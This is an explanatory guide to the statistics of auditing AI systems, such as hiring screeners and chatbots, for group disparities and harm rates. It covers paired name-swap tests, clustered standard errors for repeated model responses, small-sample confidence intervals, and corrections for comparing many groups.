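In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious applications to real US job postings. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, made different decisions on the two applications in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.16. With unrelated applications and a callback rate near 50%, the standard error would have been 0.46 points, and matching the paired precision would have taken more than eight times as many applications. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, though two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for testing many models.

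A paired test cannot show whether the model selects real members of the two groups at similar rates. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that deletes names and pronouns before scoring. It would pass every name-swap test, yet group membership could still affect its scores through the rest of the application. An applicant's school or postcode could have this effect in a screener, so an employer who has run a paired test still needs the impact ratio.

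The result also depends on how the auditor signals the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and direction of a disparity changed with the cue. It also cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which none of 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In that replication, switching between rating and ranking had effects comparable to those of the demographic cues. A very small standard error therefore shows precision only for the names and format the auditor used.

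*Bias in the Tails* (2026) reports that changing the name can shift individual scores without favouring either group overall. For example, if 500 pairs favoured each group, the gap would be zero even though changing the name changed the outcome in 1,000 pairs. Auditors should therefore publish b and c as well as the gap.

### Repeated responses from a language model

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor can collect many responses from very few prompts. Suppose a chatbot never gives a harmful answer to 90% of the prompts in some category, and gives one half the time to the other 10%, so its true harm rate is 5%. If an auditor picks 10 prompts at random and collects 100 responses to each, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the prompts can draw a harmful answer and all 1,000 responses are harmless. With one response to each of 1,000 different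 prompts, the auditor would expect about 50 harmful responses.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the standard statistics for this problem. Each prompt has its own harm rate. Let B be the variance of these rates between prompts, and W the average variance between repeated responses to one prompt. With m prompts and K responses to each,

variance of the measured harm rate = B/m + W/(mK)

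In the example, B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. With 10 prompts and 100 responses to each, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 1,000 independent cases. The effective sample size is about 21. Collecting more responses per prompt would barely help, because it reduces only the W term. Even with unlimited responses, the effective sample size would be just above 21.

To estimate the standard error from real results, the auditor can use the clustered standard error, which treats all the responses to one prompt as a cluster. For each prompt, subtract the overall mean from every response's score and add up the differences to get a total D. Then, with N responses in all,

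clustered standard error = √(sum of D² over all prompts)/N

Suppose one of the 10 prompts gives 50 harmful responses and the others give none. The overall mean is 0.05, so D is 50 − 5 = 45 for that prompt and −5 for each of the other nine. The squares add up to 2,250, and √2,250/1,000 is 4.7 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 0.7. (With so few clusters even 4.7 is slightly low, and statisticians often multiply the variance by m/(m − 1), here 10/9.)

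The same correction applies to any related cases, such as several hospital stays by one patient or translations of one question. Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a test with several questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases similarly, by resampling whole questions. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now calculates both clustered standard errors and power.

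If the total number of responses, mK, is fixed, the W term is fixed too, and only more prompts reduce the variance. Repeats make sense when prompts are scarce or expensive. The most economical K is √(cW/B), where c is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of a response. If a prompt costs 100 times as much as a response, the best K in the example is about 11. The model's temperature controls how random its answers are, but setting it to zero is not a substitute for repeats. Doing so can change the harm rate itself, and Miller gives an example in which it triples the variance between questions.

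Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. Pairing the results removes much of the variation in difficulty. Most of the remaining variation comes from the models' changing answers, which averaging over repeats reduces. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this pattern was typical across many tests. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together reduced the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data came from tests with right and wrong answers, so auditors should check whether the pattern holds for harm rates.

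NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only the W term matters for the fixed set, so 1,000 responses to 10 prompts can precisely measure accuracy on those 10 prompts. An auditor estimating accuracy on the wider population needs both terms. NIST also recommends mixed models, a form of regression that estimates the two parts of the variance separately. In its tests on 22 language models, the mixed models gave narrower confidence intervals, but they require more assumptions.

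NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to choose the number of questions by power analysis, run each question several times and report the uncertainty. NAAIMES is an international network of government AI institutes, and its document builds on a NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened for comment in January 2026 and includes practices for analyzing and reporting results. The NAAIMES document mainly covers capability tests and excludes tests of how models tend to behave, but the same arithmetic applies to harm rates.

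Collecting more prompts does not remove error from the grader, the person or model that labels each response as harmful or not. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examined 141 responses from a safety benchmark and attributed 44% of the variance in the average score to the choice of grader. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out whether prompts, graders or repeats contribute most to the error.

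### Adjusting the sample as results come in

The sample-size formulas require rates that the auditor does not yet know. In adaptive sampling, the auditor starts with a few cases from every group, estimates each group's variance, and then collects more cases from the groups where they will help most.

Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, show that the best way to divide a sample among groups depends on the goal. Suppose one group has a harm rate of 50% and another 10%, and the auditor can examine 1,000 cases. To minimize the average variance of the two estimates, the auditor should take 625 cases from the first group and 375 from the second. To make the less precise estimate as precise as possible, the auditor should take 735 and 265.

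An adaptive rule can go wrong if it relies on early estimates. If the first five cases in a group are all harmless, the estimated variance is zero, and a rule that used this estimate would never sample that group again. The algorithm by Aznag and colleagues instead uses an upper confidence bound on the variance, which remains high until the group has enough cases. The gain over collecting equal numbers from each group is small when all the rates lie between 30% and 70%, since the variances then differ by less than a fifth, but much larger when one group's rate is 50% and another's is 2%.

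*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses adaptive sampling to check data labels. It favours groups with many unchecked records and high uncertainty, and guarantees every group a minimum share. Some records are therefore more likely to be sampled than others, so the auditor has to record those probabilities and reweight. The method also includes a stopping rule. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every batch, and stops as soon as it is conclusive, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals that allows for this repeated checking.

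Other methods choose which individual cases to query. The algorithm in *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) keeps a set of candidate models that match every answer the audited model has given so far, and queries the audited model only on cases where the candidates disagree. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) develops active auditing for language models that the auditor can query but not inspect. These methods can reduce the number of queries, but they don't increase the number of people in a small group.

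### When the required number does not exist

If 40 people from the small group apply each year, reaching 85 applicants takes just over two years and reaching 780 takes almost twenty. The employer will have replaced the screener long before then. Combining data from several sites or years helps only if the same model screened similar applicants for similar jobs, since pooling different jobs can conceal disparities.

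The auditor can sometimes examine most or all of a small group. When a sample of n comes from a finite population of N, the variance of the estimated rate is multiplied by 1 − n/N. If only 50 people from the group applied last year and the auditor examined 40 of them, the standard error of their selection rate falls from 7.7 to 3.5 percentage points. Examining all 50 would reduce it to zero. The smaller error applies only to the rate for last year's applicants, not to next year's.

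Raising the compliance test's allowed error risk from 5% to 20% also reduces the number of people needed. A screener with equal rates then needs about 70 people, down from 150, for an 80% chance of passing.

Some groups will remain too small whatever the auditor does. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that in the smallest groups, even an extreme disparity may not be conclusive. The auditor can still run a paired test, or borrow information from other groups using the methods in a later section. The auditor should publish the minimum detectable effect with the verdict, so that readers of the screener's audit know that a sample of 40 would often miss a gap of less than 21 points.

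## Computing an interval for one small group

The screener selected 40% of the small group in the audit data, but its true selection rate for that group could be well above or below 40%. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably consistent with the data. If many auditors each drew their own random sample and calculated a 95% interval from it, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage, which is far below 95% for some popular methods when samples are small.

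### Four intervals for 16 selections out of 40

The textbook method is the Wald interval, which takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the screener, this is 0.4 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/40), or 24.8% to 55.2%.

The Wald interval calculates the standard error from the measured rate, which may itself be wrong. The Wilson interval instead tries each possible true rate p with the standard error that p would produce. It includes p if the measured rate p̂ is close enough:

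|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The screener's Wilson interval is 26.3% to 55.4%. For a quick approximation, an auditor can add two selections and two rejections to the data and use the Wald formula. The data then show 18 selections out of 44, which gives an interval of 26.4% to 55.4%. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) recommends this adjusted version for routine use, especially in small samples.

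The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which 16 or more selections would occur in 2.5% of samples, and its upper limit is the rate at which 16 or fewer would. For the screener, the limits are 24.9% and 56.7%. The method's coverage is never below 95% and usually above it, so the interval is wider than it needs to be.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a distribution of how plausible each true rate was before the data were collected. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s selections among n people, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), a standard distribution for an unknown rate. For the screener this is Beta(17, 25), and its middle 95% runs from 26.3% to 55.5%.

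Unlike a confidence interval, the Bayesian result lets the auditor state a probability for the true rate itself. If the reference group's rate is exactly 50%, the screener has a 52% probability of meeting the 40% pass mark. That figure depends on the prior. Suppose the auditor starts from a strong belief in equal treatment, equivalent to having already seen 100 applicants from the small group with half of them selected. The probability of meeting the pass mark is then 96%, almost entirely because of the imaginary applicants. The auditor should therefore fix the prior along with the pass rule, before seeing the data. (A later section covers priors learned from other groups.)

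All four methods lead to the conclusion that the true rate is unlikely to be below about 25% or above about 57%. This range includes both the 40% pass mark and the 50% that equal treatment would give, so the auditor cannot claim a violation, compliance or equality.

The auditor should use a 90% Clopper–Pearson interval for a verdict under the violation and compliance tests, which also leave 5% on each side. The verdict is compliance if the whole interval is above 40% and a violation if the whole interval is below it. The screener's interval runs from 26.9% to 54.2%, so the verdict is still "undecided".

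The same formulas work for error rates. In the diabetes study by Yata and colleagues, the Wilson interval is 27% to 81% for catching 5 of 9 older diabetics and 45% to 94% for catching 7 of 9.

### The gap and the impact ratio

An interval for the gap also has to allow for error in the reference group's rate. NCSS's *Two Proportions*, a software manual, reports that Newcombe compared eleven methods in 1998 and recommended one that combines the two groups' Wilson intervals. Let p₁ be the reference group's measured rate, with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, and p₂ the small group's, with limits l₂ and u₂. The Newcombe interval for the gap p₁ − p₂ is

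lower limit = (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper limit = (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

The gap is smallest when the reference rate is low and the small group's rate is high, so the lower limit uses l₁ and u₂. The formula adds the squares because errors in independent samples partly cancel. For the screener, the reference group's Wilson limits are 47.8% and 52.2%, and the interval for the gap is −5.6 to +23.8 percentage points. The auditor can say that the screener probably disadvantages the small group by no more than about 24 points and favours it by no more than about 6. The true gap could also be zero or twice as large as the measured one.

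The traditional interval for a ratio, the Katz log interval, applies the Wald method to the logarithm of the ratio. For the screener it gives 0.55 to 1.17. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) warn in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions* that this method performs poorly unless the sample is large. It also cannot be computed if the screener selects nobody in the small group, because zero has no logarithm.

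When the reference group is large, a simple alternative is to divide the small group's Wilson limits by the reference rate. This gives an interval of 0.53 to 1.11, and allowing for error in the reference rate changes each limit by less than 0.01. The screener's true impact ratio could be far below the 0.80 tolerance or slightly above 1.

If both groups are small, the auditor needs a score interval for the ratio, which extends Wilson's approach to two groups. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists software that calculates one. The guide also mentions a package that offers only the Wald interval for a difference, which the guide does not recommend. Auditors should therefore check which interval their software uses by default.

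### When there are no events, or only one

The choice of method hardly matters for 16 selections out of 40, but it matters a lot when one outcome is rare. Suppose an auditor gives a chatbot 40 independent prompts on a medical topic and finds either zero or one harmful answer. The table compares the resulting 95% intervals with those for the screener.

| Method | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
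| Wald | 0% to 0% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 24.8% to 55.2% |
| Simple bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.5% | 25.0% to 55.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 8.8% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 26.3% to 55.4% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 24.9% to 56.7% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.06% to 8.6% | 0.6% to 12.9% | 26.3% to 55.5% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% to 6.0% | 0.3% to 11.1% | 25.9% to 55.4% |

With no harmful answers, the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald interval contains only zero and seems to prove that the chatbot is harmless. With one harmful answer, the interval includes negative rates, which are impossible.

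The simple bootstrap draws 40 answers at random from the 40 collected, putting each one back before the next draw. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting harm rates as the interval. If none of the collected answers is harmful, every redrawn sample has a harm rate of zero, so this interval also shrinks to zero. At a true harm rate of 2%, 45% of samples of 40 contain no harmful answers, so the coverage of either method is at most 55%, and repeating the bootstrap draws more times can't raise it.

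The Wilson interval avoids this collapse, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it because many of the study's rates are close to zero. But at very low rates, the Wilson interval can miss the true rate too often. If the true harm rate is 0.4%, about 15% of samples of 40 contain at least one harmful answer, and even with only one, the Wilson interval starts just above 0.4%. Its coverage is therefore only about 85%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for one harmful answer starts at 0.06%, so it still includes the true rate. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) likewise favours a narrower version of Clopper–Pearson for rates near 0% or 100%, and Wilson for rates nearer 50%.

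The Bayesian interval depends much more on the prior when there are few events. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is another common choice for an auditor with no particular expectation, but it gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior moves the screener's limits by less than half a percentage point. When there are no harmful answers, the same switch lowers the upper limit from 8.6% to 6.0%.

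A more confident prior lowers the upper limit much further. Beta(1, 99) has an average of 1% and carries about as much weight as 100 earlier cases. With this prior and no harmful answers in 40, the upper limit is 2.6%. If the tolerance were 5%, the chatbot would pass under this prior but not under the other two, and the pass would depend mainly on cases that the auditor never tested.

When no harmful answers are found, the uniform-prior interval also starts at 0.06% rather than zero, because it cuts off 2.5% of the distribution at each end. The data don't rule out a true rate of zero, so an auditor who finds no harmful answers should set the lower limit to zero.

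### Evidence from language-model evaluations

Developers often report Wald intervals for language models, following guidance such as Miller's. The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent cases approximately follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the method with fewer than a few hundred questions. On a real 20-question test of tool use, they found that some models' Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

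To measure coverage, they simulated tests in which they knew each model's true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, then simulated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at each test size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wald and bootstrap intervals did worse on the smaller tests, while Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to their stated coverage.

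For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of those two and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too wide. For comparing two models, they prefer Bayesian intervals, partly because standard software libraries lack Newcombe's method, although it takes only a few lines of code. They also prefer a Bayesian method for metrics that are not simple averages, such as the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the model flags. In small samples of questions grouped into related clusters, the clustered standard error also gave intervals that were too narrow.

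The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes. A Bayesian interval then always has the right coverage on average. When the researchers drew accuracies from other distributions, some of the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but the problem shrank as the number of questions grew. They also tested fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%, but not the very low rates that matter for safety. At a true harm rate of 0.5%, 300 prompts produce no harmful answers 22% of the time, so "a few hundred" cases are not always enough for the Wald interval.

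Bowyer and colleagues accept that the CLT works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that evaluators cannot easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and that the better methods are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

The closest thing to a reply is *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which tested more methods at twelve fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%. Averaged over those rates, the Wald interval's coverage was 69% with 15 cases, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. The bootstrap did about as badly, while the Wilson interval's coverage was 95% or 96% at every size. Arawjo therefore agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about single rates, and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 cases.

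The two papers disagree about paired tests. Arawjo reports that the Bayesian method for paired results gets worse beyond about 125 cases, and prefers an interval by Bonett and Price. That method adds one to each of the two counts of disagreeing pairs and two to the total number of pairs, then applies the Wald formula. Its lowest coverage in any simulated setting was 92%, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method. Arawjo has not yet validated the software's intervals for comparisons between separate groups of people, so this evidence is not a reason to replace Newcombe's method for the screener's gap.

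### A test that adapts to group size

An audit of many intersectional groups usually includes some groups with thousands of people and others with ten or fewer. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, by Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, offers one procedure for all of them. The procedure compares each group's selection rate with everyone else's and reports a violation if the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero.

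For large groups, the procedure uses the Wald interval for the gap. The paper proves that this works in large samples even when the number of people from each group is random. The paper's variance formula reduces to the first section's formula for a gap.

One Bayesian method for small groups is called the Dirichlet–multinomial. The auditor sorts everyone into four cells by whether they were selected or rejected and whether they are inside or outside the group. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to several probabilities that add up to one. A flat prior treats every combination of the four cell probabilities as equally plausible, and updating it means adding one to each count. The screener's counts become 17, 25, 1,001 and 1,001. A computer then draws thousands of sets of probabilities from the updated distribution, calculates the gap for each set, and takes the middle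 95% of those gaps as the interval.

Under this model, the small group's selection rate follows Beta(17, 25), as it did with the uniform prior. The interval for the gap is again about −6 to +24 points, so the procedure reports no significant violation.

The procedure uses the Wald test if all four cells contain at least 30 people, and the Bayesian test otherwise. Counting each cell is better than counting the whole group, because a group of 500 with only five selections still needs a small-sample method. Zhang and Chu left out groups with too few cases, whereas Ferrara and colleagues keep them and change the method. An auditor could also avoid switching tests by using the Bayesian test for every group, since the two intervals converge as the data grow.

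Ferrara and colleagues also calculate resolution limits, the smallest groups in which their test could detect a disadvantage. If half of all applicants are rejected, the test can detect a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if at least nine are rejected. If 90% of all applicants are rejected, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

The figure of 35 follows from the flat prior. After n rejections and no selections, the probability that the group's true selection rate is 10% or more is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This must fall below 2.5%, the share that a 95% interval leaves at each end. It is 2.503% with 34 people and 2.25% with 35. By the same calculation, if 98% of applicants are rejected, the group needs 182 members. Disadvantage is therefore hardest to prove where selection is rare, such as for elite jobs or scholarships, even if nobody from the group is selected.

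The test assumes that the model treats groups equally unless the data show otherwise, so a group below the resolution limit passes no matter how badly the model treats it. Ferrara and colleagues present the limits as a way to work out how much data an audit needs and to prevent false alarms. Both uses are helpful, but an auditor should list a group below the limit as untested rather than as passing.

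The researchers argue that a significance test removes the need for an arbitrary threshold. But their test, like any test of equality, doesn't account for how large a gap is tolerable. In their experiments on income data, it flagged a large group whose gap was below a 10-point threshold.

In their experiments, the test also gave steadier results than the threshold. Across 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, the 10-point threshold flagged one small group about half the time, while the test never flagged it. But a test that could never flag any group would be just as consistent, and the true gaps in these data are unknown, so the comparison cannot show which method was right. An auditor can still use the procedure's interval, but should compare it with the tolerance instead of zero.

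### Which interval to use

The table assumes independent cases. The cut-off of five events is a rule of thumb, and "events" means whichever outcome is rarer.

| Metric | Counts | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| One selection rate, error rate or harm rate | Five or more events | Wilson |
| One selection rate, error rate or harm rate | Fewer than five events | Clopper–Pearson |
| One rate with relevant earlier evidence | Any | Bayesian, with the prior fixed and published beforehand |
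| Gap between two separate groups | Any, including zero | Newcombe |
| Impact ratio | Large reference group | The small group's Wilson or Clopper–Pearson limits, divided by the reference rate |
| Impact ratio | Both groups small | Score interval for a ratio |
| Gap from a paired test | Any | Bonett–Price |
| F1 score | Any | Bayesian, using the counts of correct and incorrect predictions |

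## Comparing many groups and naming the worst

Most audits compare several groups, and each extra group raises the chance that noise will produce a bad result for at least one of them. Suppose the screener's audit covers ten groups of 40 people, and its true selection rate is 50% for every group. Each group has about an 8% chance of falling below the 0.80 mark, which happens if the screener selects 15 or fewer of its members. The chance that none of the ten falls below the mark is 0.923¹⁰, or about 45%. A screener with equal true selection rates therefore fails for at least one group in about 55% of audits.

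The measured gaps also look large. The lowest of the ten measured rates averages about 38% and the highest about 62%, so an auditor who subtracts the lowest from the highest will report a gap of about 24 points on average when the true gap is zero. The exaggeration is smaller when the groups really differ, but it doesn't go away. The measured gap between the two groups whose true rates are furthest apart is right on average. The largest measured gap is never smaller than that one and is sometimes larger, so on average it overstates the largest true gap.

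Despite this exaggeration, an audit can miss a group that the screener really treats badly. If one of the ten groups has a true rate of 35%, that group still passes in 31% of audits. In about a third of audits, one of the other nine groups has the lowest measured rate, so an auditor who names only the worst group will name the wrong one.

### Summary measures that grow with noise

Auditors comparing dozens of groups often reduce the results to one number. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines six such measures. Three depend on extreme groups: the largest rate minus the smallest, the largest divided by the smallest, and the greatest distance of any group from the average. The other three describe the overall spread: the mean absolute deviation (the average distance from the average), the variance, and the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure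 inequality. In the paper's simulations, all six were too high on average.

They also proved this for several of the measures. For the mean absolute deviation, the proof rests on the point from the first section that errors no longer cancel once an auditor drops the sign of a gap. For the variance, the proof gives the exact size of the error:

average measured variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance of the groups

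In the audit of ten equal groups, each group's sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5/40 = 0.00625. Even though the true rates are the same, the measured variance between groups therefore averages 0.00625, a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points.

The error can also make one attribute look more unequal than another. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for everyone, and an auditor divides 5,000 people into 10 age groups and, separately, into 100 language groups. Noise alone gives measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.8 points across the age groups and 5.7 points across the language groups. A developer who trusted these figures would work on language first, although neither attribute has any disparity.

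Because the formula gives the size of the error, the auditor can subtract it. The corrected variance is the measured variance minus the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/n over the groups, where p̂ is a group's measured rate. Lum and colleagues trace this correction to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran. The correction can give a negative variance, which they replace with zero. This makes the result easier to report but reintroduces a small upward error when the true variance is near zero.

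### Why the bootstrap needs a second correction

An auditor who wants an interval for the corrected variance might redraw people within each group, recalculate the corrected variance, and repeat. This gives intervals that are much too high. The measured rates already differ from the true rates by one round of sampling noise, and redrawing from them adds a second round, but the correction subtracts only one. The variance of a redrawn rate around the true rate p is

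2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

For a group of 40 with a rate of 50%, this is 0.0123, almost twice the original 0.00625. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts this larger amount from each redrawn sample.

To test the method, Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups, with either 50 people in each group or between 10 and 90. The model's accuracy was either 80% for every group or spread evenly from 10% to 90% across groups. The table shows how often the 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

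| Accuracy across groups | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model was equally accurate for every group, the first two methods reported a disparity every time. The double-corrected intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time in those rows, partly because they cannot extend below zero. They therefore miss a true value of zero only when their lower end is above zero.

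The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 US census records. They compared eight age groups, five racial groups and the 40 combinations of age and race. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero for both age and race, which would normally be strong evidence of a disparity. After the double correction, both intervals included zero.

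As with the equality test, that result does not show that the true positive rates are equal. A variance is also poor at detecting one badly treated group among many. If 39 groups of 40 people have a true rate of 50% and one has 35%, the true variance between groups is about 0.0006, less than half the standard error of its estimate. An auditor can use the corrected variance to judge whether a model's performance varies across groups, but needs separate tests to identify which groups the model harms.

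*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure that counts only the part of each group's disparity that sampling variation cannot explain. The paper uses it in training, where ordinary fairness penalties can lead a model to fit noise. In an audit, the measure errs in the opposite direction from the uncorrected variance, because it is close to zero for any very small group, however badly the model treats that group.

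### Testing every group

To find out which groups exceed the tolerance, the auditor tests each group separately and corrects for the number of tests. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error risk by the number of groups. With ten groups, an accepted risk of 5% becomes 0.5% per test. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the chances for the ten tests, so it stays at or below 5% even if the groups overlap. In a group of 40, the screener fails the uncorrected violation test at 10 selections or fewer, and the corrected test at 7 or fewer.

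An auditor who wants to claim that all ten groups comply can test each group at 5%, without a correction, and require every one to pass. If any group is outside tolerance, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the whole claim has at most a 5% chance of being wrong. But a fair model will hardly ever pass if the groups are small. A screener with equal rates passes in one group of 40 about 32% of the time, and in ten such groups about once in 100,000 audits. For an 80% chance of passing in all ten, each group needs about 330 people, compared with 150 when there is only one group. An auditor who wants to list the groups that comply, with at most a 5% chance of any mistake on the list, does need the correction.

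The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm. When there are many groups, an auditor might accept a few false alarms in exchange for finding more violations. The false discovery rate is the average share of flagged groups that are actually within tolerance, counting an audit with no flags as zero. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, keeps this rate below a chosen level such as 5%.

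The procedure uses each group's p-value, here the chance that a screener exactly at the tolerance would select so few people. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/10, the second with 5% × 2/10, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit, then flags that group and every group before it. In the table, the screener selected 6 to 10 people from each of five groups of 40, and at least 16 from each of the other five.

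| People selected | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0006 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.0021 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.0156 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.0352 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag all five groups. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four, and Bonferroni flags the first two. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits loosen as violations accumulate, because one false flag among several correct ones is a smaller share of the total. If no group exceeds the tolerance, every flag is false, and the procedure limits the chance of any flag to 5%, as Bonferroni does. Tang and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg in their simulated audit of 26 groups, which is one reason their certification test missed so many violations. With 26 groups, the procedure can flag one group alone only if its p-value is below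 0.002.

### Certifying and flagging

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) recommend one guarantee for certifying that a model performs acceptably for a group and another for flagging a group that it harms. They consider a false certificate worse than a false flag, so for certification they calculate simultaneous bounds, which are all correct at once with a stated probability. For flagging, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

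A group's disparity is its average result minus a target, such as the population average. For selection rates, the auditor needs a lower bound on this disparity to say that a group's rate is at most a certain number of points below the target. A Bonferroni correction would give valid bounds, but it wastes information when groups overlap. Women over 55 are also women, so the errors in the two groups' rates tend to move together, which a bootstrap can take into account.

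The auditor resamples the whole dataset with replacement and recalculates every group's disparity. For each group, the resampled disparity minus the measured one stands in for the unknown error, which is the measured disparity minus the true one. The auditor records the largest error across the groups, repeats the process several hundred times, and takes the 95th percentile of these largest errors, t*. Subtracting t* from every measured disparity would give simultaneous lower bounds, meaning bounds that hold for all groups at once. But the errors in tiny groups are so large and unstable that they would determine t*, and every large group would get the same huge correction.

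Cherian and Candès therefore multiply each group's error by the group's share of the original data and by its share of the redrawn data, which reduces the influence of tiny groups. Undoing this multiplication at the end gives

lower bound = measured disparity − t*/(group's share)²

This version is valid but has the opposite problem. A group that makes up 2% of the data gets a correction 625 times as large as a group that makes up 50%, although its standard error is only about five times as large. The final version divides each error by a scale s before taking the largest, and multiplies by s again at the end:

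lower bound = measured disparity − t* × s/(group's share)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the results multiplied by the group's share of the data to the power 1.5. The corrections then grow in line with the standard errors, so the correction for the 2% group is five times that for the 50% group. For groups below a chosen size, such as 1% of the data, s stops shrinking. With that cutoff, a 0.5% group's correction is four times a 1% group's, instead of 1.4 times. The bounds for the smallest groups are still valid but often too wide to use. Cherian and Candès also advise using one standard deviation for all groups, because estimating it separately for each group can make the bounds less reliable in small samples.

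One simulation calculated bounds for a model's error over many overlapping ranges of its input, and counted how many of the ranges with acceptable error the bounds could certify. With 400 records, the scaled bounds certified 43% of these ranges and the unscaled bounds 15%. With 100 records, the figures were 15% and 4%. The scaled bounds were supposed to be correct for all ranges at once in 90% of trials, but were correct in only 84% with 100 records and 88% with 1,600.

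The paper's main example is an audit of COMPAS using records for 6,781 people, divided by race, sex and age. (The paper gives the number of groups as 58 in one place and 48 in another.) The audit flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. Among Black defendants, it flagged mainly younger people. It also flagged nearly every other group under 25, which an audit by race alone would have missed.

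The researchers then looked at positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who did reoffend. The audit flagged women, women under 25 and White women under 25 for values more than 5 points below average. These three groups are nested, so the flags may all reflect one disparity among young White women. The researchers could also certify with 90% confidence that the value was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants.

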